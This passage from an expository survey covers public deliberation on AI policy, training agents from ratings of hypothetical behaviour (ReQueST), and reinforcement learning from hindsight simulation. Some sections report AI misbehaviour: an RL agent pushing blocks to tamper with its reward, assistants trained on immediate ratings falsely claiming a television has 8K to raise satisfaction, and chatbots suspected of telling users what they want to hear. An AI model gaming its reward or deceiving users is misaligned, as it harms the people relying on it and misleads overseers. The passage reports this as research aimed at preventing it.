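Some polls also have a control group, which answers both surveys but doesn't read the materials or join the discussions. This matters because many people change their answers when simply asked again. If support for a proposal rises by ten points among participants and by four in the control group, deliberation accounts for about six of those ten points.

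In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups for a poll on Colorado's AI law, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado sample is so small that if half of the 52 supported a proposal, statewide support could easily be 14 points higher or lower.

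### What panels wanted from AI agents

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held its Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. The 503 participants came from the United States and India. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences instead of guessing from their language or location.

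People were more open to riskier uses when agents had safeguards than when they didn't. This doesn't show that people became more favourable between the first survey and the second, and both summaries describe the difference without percentages. Their openness also depends on what they pictured. A user can check a bank transfer before it goes out, but no official could check every refund that ten thousand agents pay, so accepting the first arrangement doesn't mean accepting the second.

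Stanford announced another forum, with more companies, for later in 2026. That summer, the lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* (2026) listed only the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum as a past poll.

A related forum offers detailed figures. Also in November 2025, Meta and the lab asked 319 Americans about AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. More than half of them (57.9%) spent no time on AI tools for work or school. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports how many supported three ways of controlling the glasses, both today and in a future ten years away in which such glasses are common:

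| Who decides what the glasses record | Today, before | Today, after | In ten years, before | In ten years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses, without asking | 18.2% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 16.2% |
| The glasses, but they ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 46.9% | 40.5% |
| The wearer | 72.5% | 85.5% | 74.1% | 82.6% |

Support for letting today's glasses decide hardly changed, but opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. The share with no opinion fell by 9.4 points and the share in the middle by 6.4, so the discussions seem to have mainly helped undecided people take a side. Being asked twice probably doesn't explain this, because in an earlier Meta forum that Goyal and colleagues analysed, "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and only from 8.3% to 8.2% in the control group. The report on the glasses compares participants with a control group only at the start,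 so some of the other changes might have happened without any discussion.

People gave similar answers about today and about ten years from now, although many expected the technology to manage better on its own by then. This may be because they care about control no matter how well the glasses work. But each person answered both versions of the question, and some may have repeated their answer about today to be consistent. Asking each person only one version, chosen at random, would show whether the future setting changes people's answers.

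Participants also learned more about terminology than about how AI works. The share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, rose from 51.2% to 78.7%, while the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12.0% to 13.4%. This limited understanding may not matter much for AI glasses, because people already know what it is like to be filmed. It would matter more for the tax office, where a good judgment depends on understanding that ten thousand copies of an agent may all make the same mistake.

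### Surveys without discussion

Short surveys cost much less than panels, and on some points they reach the same result. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, using 45 written scenarios. Each person read nine, one from each area of life, such as travel, health and personal finance. They were more willing to hand an agent tasks in communication and travel than in physical health, mental health and professional work. Many said in their own words that an agent could do most of a task as long as a person kept some oversight or the final decision.

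The panels also wanted final approval and were cautious about medicine. A survey may be enough if a developer only needs to know whether people want final approval. But panelists and survey respondents were mostly imagining relying on an agent, and both groups may have made the same mistakes. Their wish for final approval might weaken after a hundred approval requests.

The forum and survey results are harder to reconcile on privacy. Forum participants named privacy as a condition for accepting riskier uses. In the survey, concern about privacy did not predict how much people wanted to automate a task once the researchers had accounted for other factors, such as trust in the agent. Both results can be true, because people who worry about privacy may also trust agents less, in which case the effect would be attributed to trust.

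Another survey shows that people's answers depend on whether they are judging for themselves or for others. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey that gave 200 American adults 12 scenarios set in homes and hospitals. In one, an agent alerts people when an elderly parent has fallen. For each scenario, participants rated whether they would seek out the service, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others. They were far keener on the agents for other people than for themselves.

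Some of them may not have needed the service, but the gap should concern anyone who collects ratings. A contractor judging the tax office is mostly judging for other people, and might be less tolerant of an agent that handled their own refund. Instructions should therefore specify whose point of view to take. Mathur and colleagues also told participants to assume that every agent performed at least as well as an average person. This keeps guesses about competence out of the answers, but the answers then don't apply to agents that perform worse.

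### Reasons or group pressure

People might change their minds in a discussion because they heard a good argument or because they wanted to agree with the group. Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of each in three large polls. They first measured how far deliberation changed the order of people's opinions. Suppose Dina rates a proposal at 8 and Emil rates it at 4. If both move towards the average, to 7 and 5, Dina is still the keener of the two. If Dina develops doubts and Emil is won over, they swap places. Kendall's τ summarises this for every pair of people:

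τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs that swapped

A τ of 1 means no pairs swapped places, and 0 means half of them did. In Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, the median τ across 44 questions was 0.327 for people who deliberated and 0.385 for the control group. On 41 of the questions, τ was lower for the people who deliberated. A larger forum in 32 countries showed the same pattern on 69 of 71 questions.

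Goyal and colleagues suggest that people were reconsidering their views and not just drifting towards the middle. However, the effect is small. The two medians imply that about 66% of pairs kept their order after deliberation, compared with 69% in the control group, so most of the swapping occurs even without discussion. Group pressure could also produce the extra swaps. If Dina joined a group of sceptics and Emil a group of enthusiasts, they could have swapped places by going along with their groups.

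Transcripts of a third poll, held with 38 American colleges and universities, give more direct evidence. A language model scored 6,232 statements on how far they supported a proposal (0 for opposition, 1 for neutrality, 2 for support), whether they gave examples or anecdotes, and whether they added anything new. For each additional point in a group's average support score, its members' ratings of the proposal rose by 1.6 points out of 10. Even among members who had said nothing about the proposal, ratings rose by 1.2 points.

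The link was stronger in groups that gave more examples and anecdotes, which suggests that reasons mattered. New points made no detectable difference. But the score for examples and anecdotes doesn't measure whether a reason was good, so a vivid story about a neighbour's cancelled benefits could earn a high score even if such cases are very rare.

Some people may also have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials and only then spoken in favour, in which case their statements would be a result of the change. Researchers could separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of pressure to agree by showing some groups only the arguments and others only how many people agreed.

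### Who chooses the information and the questions

A survey between the reading and the discussion would show how much the briefing materials alone change people's minds. Organisers in South Korea did this in 2017 with a panel on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes surveys before participants received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. The forums that Goyal and colleagues studied had surveys only before the briefing and after the experts had spoken, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from each part.

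Stanford asks outside experts to check its materials. For the Industry-Wide Forum, these included academics and non-profit organisations. This should catch errors and one-sided arguments, but someone still has to decide which facts to include. A briefing on AI glasses that describes how they help blind people will probably produce different ratings from one that describes how stalkers could use them.

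The choice of questions may matter even more. Meta's two guiding questions for the Industry-Wide Forum are how people should use AI agents and where users see most value in them. Both assume that companies will build agents and people will use them. Yet in a poll cited in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly on how fast AI should advance, independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly could reject the premise of the companies' questions. Participants in a company's forum can oppose every proposal on the list, but the company doesn't learn from this what they would have proposed instead.

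### Whether new opinions last

A developer who trains a model on a panel's conclusions will want to know whether participants would still agree with those conclusions a year later. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), by Fishkin and colleagues, studied a poll on climate and energy with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. The researchers surveyed both groups again a year later, close to the 2022 congressional elections, to find out whether people voted according to the priorities they had formed.

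An earlier face-to-face poll affected how people intended to vote in a presidential election a year later, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater civic engagement. This is evidence that deliberation can have lasting effects, but a participant may stay more engaged in politics even after their opinion of hydrogen fuel has returned to what it was. To show that changes in opinion last, researchers need to compare each person's answers to the same proposals at all three times.

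Opinions about AI agents raise a further difficulty because the agents change within a year. Someone who opposed giving an agent access to their bank account in 2025 might accept it in 2026 after using one every day, and that wouldn't mean the effect of the panel's discussion had worn off.

### Discussing policy with a language model

Panels are expensive, and people already discuss politics with language models. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether these conversations change opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll. It used 65 proposals from four Stanford polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about AI chatbots, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting. 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six models, and rated them again. A quarter chatted about travel instead, as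 a control group.

The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the conversations. This pattern held for both the chatbot and political proposals but not in the control group, so the effect came from discussing the topic. The six models had very similar effects.

Agreement in direction is fairly weak. Suppose a panel's average ratings of three proposals change by +1.0, +0.5 and −0.5, and the conversations change them by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2. The changes have the same direction for every proposal, but the conversations moved people less than half as far. An average can also hide what happened to individuals. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, but the conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues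 suspect that the models told users what they wanted to hear, which people with opposing views are less likely to do.

The models' training data may also have included material about the polls, since Stanford publishes the results. Part of the match could then come from the models repeating arguments that panels had found persuasive.

Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls, partly because a model might sometimes inform people better than a panel would. They see the comparison as a way to spot influence that needs investigating. For example, if conversations with a company's model made people more supportive of weak rules for AI companies, but panel members had become less supportive, someone should find out why.

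Models do less well as substitutes for the participants. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* used the first survey of the South Korean panel to create 498 simulated citizens, who read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. They didn't reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed. Debating didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning individually did.

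### From public statements to a trained model

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, so it can't be trained directly on ratings of proposals. Constitutional AI offers a way to convert those ratings into comparisons. A developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two responses is better. Those judgments replace human raters' choices in training.

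In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used principles from the public in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *C3AI* (2025) describe the main steps:

1. Members of the public used a website called Polis to propose rules for how an AI system should behave and to vote on rules that others had proposed.
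2. The organisers identified groups of people with similar opinions and kept the statements that reached a threshold of agreement within those groups.
3. They combined related statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions of the form "Choose the response that is more X".
4. They trained a model on the result and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the model trained on public principles showed less social bias, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equal or superior. These comparisons are between whole models, so they don't show which principle made the difference. When *C3AI* reviewed this work, nobody had investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. A participant whose statement made the final list therefore could not have learned whether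 it changed the model's behaviour.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a form of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when the user disagrees with them. Requiring agreement within separate groups of voters gives minorities some protection, but it also tends to remove divisive statements, which are often the ones on which a developer most needs guidance.

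OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which funded experiments in collective decision-making, met similar problems. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, public opinion shifted often, participation was biased, and views on polarising issues were hard to combine. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own models should repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise a constitution with public participation. This would suit changing opinions better than a single vote. The companies in the Industry-Wide Forum have been less specific about how they will use its findings. Meta says that participants considered "product and policy decisions", and neither its summary nor Stanford's mentions training a model on the results.

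Suppose a developer turned the forum's main finding into the principle that a model should choose the response that leaves high-stakes decisions to a human. In the tax office, response A halts all refunds before an official has agreed to the halt, and response B keeps making illegal payments until the official reads the report on Monday. Each could count as a high-stakes decision made without a human, so the principle doesn't settle which is better. The model would have to choose an interpretation that no participant had considered.

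The developer could instead give a panel the tax office case itself, with both responses, and ask for a rating before and after the discussion. A few hundred people can't judge the thousands of comparisons that training may need, but they could judge 20 difficult cases. The developer could keep these out of the training data and use them to check whether a model trained on the principles reaches the panel's verdicts.

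## Training an agent from ratings of imagined behaviour

If a panel can judge only 20 difficult cases, someone has to choose them. A developer who writes the cases by hand will leave out whatever didn't come to mind. A program can instead generate imaginary behaviour, work out which examples would improve the reward model most, and ask people to judge those.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, were the first to set out this method in full, under the name ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). In ordinary human feedback, people rate what an agent has already done, so they can't object to a dangerous action until the agent has taken it. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give the examples of driving a robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing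 email to one's boss. ReQueST lets people object to such actions before the agent takes them, by having them rate imagined behaviour.

### How ReQueST works

1. The developer records an agent moving around at random, or people moving around safely, and uses the recordings to train a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next. Given a scene and an action, it generates the following scene.
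2. A program uses the world model to make up a short clip of behaviour, which researchers call a trajectory and write as τ. The agent need never have behaved this way.
3. A person labels each moment of the clip as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The program trains a reward model on all the labels so far and generates new clips. This repeats until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
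5. Only then does the agent act for real. It uses the world model to predict where different actions would lead, and takes those with the highest predicted reward.

Each label has a fixed value. In one experiment, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10. If the reward model gives a scene an 80% chance of being neutral and a 20% chance of being unsafe, the scene's reward is −2, and the agent will usually avoid it. Raters can also label every clip unsafe, which they can't do when they only choose between two clips.

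The program searches for clips in four ways, each with a different aim. The table's last column describes clips from a racing game in which a car should cover as much road as possible without driving onto the grass.

| The program looks for | Reason | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | Several reward models trained on the same labels disagree about the clip, so a new label is likely to change them | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
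| High predicted reward | If the person dislikes the clip, the reward model has a flaw that the agent would have exploited | Drove along the road and took a bend |
| Low predicted reward | Ordinary driving contains few disasters to learn from | Left the road as fast as it could |
| Novelty | The clip is unlike anything the person has labelled | Stayed still |

In another experiment, searching for high predicted reward exposed an error in the reward model before it could do harm. An agent had to reach a goal up and to the right of its starting point. The reward model had learned from a few early labels that positions further up and to the right were better, so it predicted high reward past the goal, in the far corner of the map. The program therefore generated positions in that corner, and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error.

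### Informative questions and comprehensible ones

For each aim, the program searches for the clip that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J(τ) measures how well the clip serves the aim, p(τ) is the clip's probability under the world model, and λ sets how much weight realism gets. Suppose a strange clip has J = 9 and log p = −10, while an ordinary one has J = 5 and log p = −2. The strange clip scores higher at λ = 0 (9 to 5), the two tie at λ = 0.5, and the ordinary clip scores higher at λ = 1 (3 to −1).

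Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to explain what makes a question informative. Suppose that in every recorded scene, either one track is empty or the train is already heading for the track with fewer people. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to divert harm onto a bystander would label all these scenes the same way, so the labels fit both views. The two people disagree only when both tracks are occupied and the train is heading for the one with more people, so ReQueST should generate that scene.

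Such a scene is rare in the recordings, so a high λ could stop the program from ever generating it for a person to rate. If λ is zero, the program might instead generate a scene in which the passengers have melted into the rails. The reward models' predictions for this scene might differ widely, but a person couldn't make sense of it.

The best λ depended on the task. A middling value worked best when the program had to learn handwritten digits missing from its labelled examples. In the racing game, the search produced incomprehensible clips even when λ was high, so the researchers had to restrict it to clips that started from a real scene and stayed close to the world model's predictions. *CRED* (2026), a later method for choosing questions, also designs the surroundings in which the behaviour takes place, because they determine which behaviour is possible.

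The realism term is a problem in strict cases because it measures how closely a clip resembles the recordings, including how common its opening scene is. No recording shows a tax office run by ten thousand agents, so the formula would penalise a clear clip of one as well as clips with melted passengers. A developer would want to exclude clips that raters can't follow and keep those that are merely new, but the term penalises both.

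Even the right question can get an unreliable answer. ReQueST relies on the person having a settled view about the scene with people on both tracks, but answers to the footbridge dilemma changed greatly when researchers moved it from paper to virtual reality. Some of the clips that the reward models score differently will be close calls for people too, and in the kidney experiments people changed their answers most often on close calls. Reddy and colleagues suggest that when the most uncertain clips are hard for the person as well as for the reward model, it may be time to stop collecting labels, because more may not help much.

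### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on simulated users, programs that labelled clips correctly according to a known rule. In the navigation task, an agent moved around a square with a goal towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. It started in the lower left corner during training, but in the upper right during the test, with the trap between it and the goal.

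The researchers compared ReQueST with two methods that collected ratings only for places the agent had visited in training. Neither method learned that the trap existed, and their agents got caught in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe positions, although the agent had visited none of them, and the agent never entered the trap. However, it reached the goal only roughly 60% to 80% of the time, according to a chart published by Leike and Reddy.

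Imagining behaviour was easy in the navigation task. The researchers had written the world model by hand, each clip was a single step, and λ was zero, so the program could in effect have any spot in the square rated for safety. When the agent started from the same corner in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. Its advantage came from getting ratings of places that the agent would reach only later.

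The racing game was harder because the program had to learn its world model from images. ReQueST's best scores were near 1,700 points, while the other two methods stayed below 1,000. The labels came from a simulated user, which can't misread a blurred picture or get bored, so these results don't show whether people could do the labelling.

### The test with human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent was in a three-dimensional arena and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge. In the other, the distance between two red blocks determined the agent's reward, so the agent could tamper with its reward by pushing a block.

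Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena, or 160 person-hours. The researchers asked them to go everywhere and look at everything without falling off or touching the blocks, then trained the world model on the recordings. The judging took only 10 person-hours. In each of two rounds, one contractor watched short generated clips, 700 across both rounds, and drew a *reward sketch* for each, a curve whose height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment.

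In the version with the cliff, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, whose agent fell off the edge more than 900 times even in its best case. Contractors committed all the unsafe acts in ReQueST's training by accident while exploring. The ReQueST agent was less capable, eating two apples on average while the standard agent ate all three. In the version with the blocks, the standard agent barely attempted the task and instead pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level.

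The sketches were important. When contractors used only the three labels from 2019, the agent could barely eat one apple, partly because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten.

The world model's training data included some falls because the contractors had made mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording containing an unsafe act, trained a new world model on the rest, and collected new sketches of the clips it generated. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. People can therefore teach an agent to avoid an accident that appears nowhere in its data.

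This probably worked because contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, and the edge is visible even in safe recordings. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some accidents give no such warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go. Deleting the only copy of the records in the tax office would also be an accident without warning.

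### A rule about apples

The contractors weren't free to decide how good each clip was. Their instructions set the height of the sketch on a scale from −10 to 10:

- 0 if no apple was in view
- 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, 7.5 for a closer one and 10 for one right in front of the agent
- −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block, even if there was an apple beside it

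A second apple earned nothing extra. The researchers treated any sketch that broke these rules as a mistake. They trained a small reward model, looked for the sketches that fitted it worst, corrected any errors, and repeated the process until they found no more.

The experiment is good evidence that people can teach an agent a known standard by rating generated clips. It doesn't test whether people can value something unfamiliar, because the researchers had supplied the values and everyone already knows that falling off a cliff is bad. Only one contractor sketched in each round, so the experiment also can't show whether different people would have agreed. If a rater gives a surprising verdict on the tax office, the developer has no known standard to correct it against.

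The contractors also spent 160 hours exploring, 16 for every hour of judging. Nobody can explore a tax office that doesn't exist, so a developer would need some other world model, such as a language model that writes out what happens next, and would have to trust it in a situation that no recordings cover.

### Errors that raters cannot see

Some errors in the contractors' clips were obvious, such as apples shimmering in and out of existence, and long clips sometimes dissolved into a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to sketch 0 if they couldn't tell what was happening, the same score as for looking at a wall. The reward model therefore couldn't distinguish scenes the contractors couldn't make out from scenes with nothing good or bad in them.

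A world model's errors are more dangerous when they look realistic. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot grasps an object in a generated clip but fails to grasp it in reality. Even a careful rater would wrongly label the clip a success. An agent that learns from many such labels will prefer actions that work only in the world model.

Longer clips make this worse, because the world model generates each new frame from frames it has already generated. If every second has a 2% chance of containing a decisive error, 82% of ten-second clips will contain no such error, compared with only 30% of one-minute clips. Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem by starting some clips just before the moment that decides success or failure. They also retrain the world model on new recordings as the robot's behaviour changes.

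Raters can miss or catch an error depending on what they are asked. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two clips of an agent in a maze. The agent reaches the goal in seven steps in the first clip, and in three in the second by passing through a wall. A rater may pick the second clip when asked which agent did better, but would pick the first when asked which clip is more realistic. *RENEW* uses answers about realism to repair the world model itself. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such answers raised the model's prediction accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. These answers came from a program with access to the correct ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do.

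Bhamidipaty and colleagues want people to catch only gross violations, such as objects passing through walls, which even infants find surprising. People have no comparable instinct for how a tax office works. If a language model falsely writes that the official read the agent's alert within a minute, the claim looks as plausible as a true one, and a rater who would have chosen B may choose A because of it. Methods that show raters the simulated consequences of an AI system's advice have the same weakness.

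### Ratings of generated video since 2025

World models improved greatly after the contractors' test, and by 2025 researchers were using them to train real robots. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) generated 400 clips for each task of a robot arm trying to follow an unfamiliar instruction or handle an unfamiliar object. People picked out the 25 to 50 clips in which the arm succeeded, and the researchers trained the robot on those. Its success rate on such tasks rose from 38.7% to 83.4%.

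This is much stronger evidence than a video game score, because real performance provides a criterion. But the robot mainly got better at understanding instructions. Guo and colleagues found their world model imprecise about collisions and sliding objects, and doubted that it could improve skill at tasks the robot already understood. The people choosing the clips also applied a familiar standard, such as whether the glove ended up in the box.

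Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used people's ratings to test robots rather than train them. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), people marked eight-second generated clips as successes or failures, and the team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The ratings put eight versions of the robot's control system in nearly the right order but understated every version's success rate. Developers can therefore use such ratings to choose between two versions, but not to predict how often a version will succeed.

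The team also edited hazards into the opening scene. In one clip, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. When the team rebuilt both scenes with real props, the robot made the same mistakes. So ReQueST's central idea, learning about dangerous behaviour before it happens, works for some physical hazards with real robots. It worked there because the team could check the clips afterwards.

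World models can also make robots look too successful when the training data contain few failures, as Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLAW*. They added real failed attempts to the data and trained an AI judge to recognise success. People labelled the real attempts, and the judge labelled the clips generated by the world model. The robot's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, 11.6 of which came from training on the generated clips.

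Many other projects have replaced the human rater in this way. *PRIMT* (2025) uses general-purpose AI models to judge made-up behaviour, and in *World-Gymnast* (2026) GPT-4o decides whether the robot in a generated clip has succeeded. GPT-4o's instructions warn that the video may contain flaws, so it might excuse the flaw that made a failure look like a success. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged 81.6% of genuine clips correctly but only about 65% of generated ones. Some of the lost accuracy may come from clips that GPT-5.4 read correctly but that showed the wrong outcome, which a human rater would also get wrong.

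People's ratings are now often used to train the automatic judges. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robots' behaviour, points out that a generated clip must be judged on both whether the robot succeeded and whether the video is faithful. GigaWorld-1, one system it describes, has raters combine the two judgments in a single four-level score, so a middling score could mean a clumsy robot in a believable video or a skilful robot in an unbelievable one.

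Other projects keep the questions separate. For *WorldPhy* (2026), four people with robotics experience rated about 2,000 generated videos on six kinds of physical error and on whether the robot followed its instructions. The errors could be brief and fill only a small part of the picture, so *WorldPhy* had GPT-6 Astra explain each reported error, and the raters looked again whenever it couldn't. This catches false alarms but does little to find errors the raters missed. In *DreamTrue* (2026), people marked defects in generated videos, including videos of actions the robot had never taken. A reward model trained on these marks helped improve the video generator. Each generated video had only one annotation, so the marks can't show how often a second look would have changed the verdict.

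The rater's job has changed since 2019, when Reddy and colleagues asked people which imagined behaviour was good. In newer projects, raters mostly judge whether the robot completed its task or whether the clip is physically possible, and both questions have right answers.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) comes closer to the original question. Its method uses no world model and describes each imaginary outcome with a few numbers. For a pandemic, these might be the share of people critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown. The program draws the numbers at random and picks the pair of outcomes whose comparison would be most informative. A rater then chooses the better outcome. The two outcomes differ in at most two respects, to make the choice easier.

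The method often recovered the intended priorities well. In one task, an agent gave insulin to a simulated patient, and a language model received a written description of what mattered. When the language model wrote the agent's reward function directly, the function's ranking of outcomes had a correlation of 0.27 with the correct ranking. The correlation was 0.85 when the model instead compared imaginary outcomes and the program learned the reward function from the model's choices. On one version of a traffic task, however, comparing outcomes gave worse results.

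All the comparisons came from a language model or a formula, and some of the outcomes may be impossible, such as an outbreak with no restrictions in which nobody falls seriously ill. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about such outcomes and propose a study with experts to find out. Asking the experts about some pairs again a week later would show whether their answers are stable and, if the pairs include both possible and impossible outcomes, whether the impossible ones make them less consistent.

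## Rating AI advice after seeing simulated consequences

Most people who rate AI assistants rate the advice before anyone has acted on it, so they don't see its consequences. If an assistant recommends a television, the rater must guess whether the buyer will be happy with it, and nearly everything the rater knows about the television comes from the assistant. The assistant can therefore earn a higher rating by making the television sound better, even if its advice is worse.

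Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that training on immediate ratings can teach an assistant to do this. In their remedy, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a world model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the rater sees the result before rating the advice. RLHS differs from ReQueST, which generates the behaviour people judge, by generating the consequences of that behaviour.

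### Foresight and hindsight value

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. The shopper's *utility*, U, is how well things turn out for them, given what they want. A rater who scores the advice straight away is estimating its *foresight value*:

foresight value = sum over all s of b(s) × U(s)

Here s is one way the world might be, such as the television having 8K resolution, and b(s) is the probability the rater gives it after the conversation. U(s) is the utility the shopper can expect if s is true, given what the advice leads them to do. The *hindsight value* replaces the rater's probabilities with the world model's, P(s):

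hindsight value = sum over all s of P(s) × U(s)

What the assistant tells the shopper can change b(s), but it can't change P(s) if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

For example, suppose a television has a 10% chance of having 8K resolution. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The assistant claims it has 8K, so the shopper becomes 95% sure and buys it. The foresight value of this advice is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. With an accurate world model, the hindsight value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. Honest advice would have led the shopper to buy nothing, for a value of 0. Raters would therefore favor the false claim if they rated the advice immediately, but honest advice if they rated it after seeing the simulated outcome.

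The world model can be inaccurate and still help. If it wrongly puts the chance of 8K at 30%, the false claim has a hindsight value of −0.4, which is still worse than the honest answer's 0. The false claim has the higher value only when the world model puts the chance above 50%. Liang and colleagues stress that these errors don't depend on what the assistant says, so it gains nothing by misleading the shopper about the product. But it can still learn to recommend whatever the world model overrates. If the world model predicts that all expensive televisions have 8K, training will push the assistant towards recommending expensive televisions.

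Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the future a rater needs to see. In their model, each step into the future multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, a number below 1. After N steps, the part that the rater hasn't seen can change a comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that raters know how good each outcome is for them and choose accordingly, apart from random error. The limit covers the harm from ending a simulation early, but not the harm from simulating the wrong events.

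### RLHS in a simulated shop

The main experiments took place in an online shop that the researchers simulated:

1. A program picks one of ten products and creates three versions of it, each with a price and eight features. The shop's information may leave some features unspecified.
2. A simulated customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want the lowest price. The assistant can see the shop's information on every feature, but the customer has to ask.
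3. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the three versions or nothing.
4. The world model shows the customer how the decision turned out, for example whether the television meets the requirement. Training on immediate ratings skips this step.
5. The customer does the same with a second assistant and says which gave better service. The assistant learns from these choices.

The researchers scored each decision separately with a simple measure of true utility. Buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid, so a customer who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable item cost $400 scores 400 / 500 = 0.8. Buying nothing scores 0 even if the shop had a suitable item, so a missed bargain counts as less serious than a bad purchase.

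Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks: the shop, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open-weight models. A larger model from the same family, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, the rater and the world model, so no person rated anything during training.

### Satisfied customers with unsuitable purchases

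As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose and their true utility fell. One version of Llama-2-7B ended with average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and average true utility of −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below 0, and none scores below −1, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. After training with hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Hindsight also raised true utility in the restaurant and course tasks, where immediate ratings had lowered it.

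In one conversation, a customer needed 8K resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said a $1,010 television had it, although the shop's information did not include that television's resolution. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television that had 8K.

Liang and colleagues also tried a weaker world model, using Llama-2-7B to simulate the outcomes of its own advice. True utility was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 with the larger model and far above −0.71. This supports the claim that a flawed simulation can help, at least when it only has to show whether a product has a feature.

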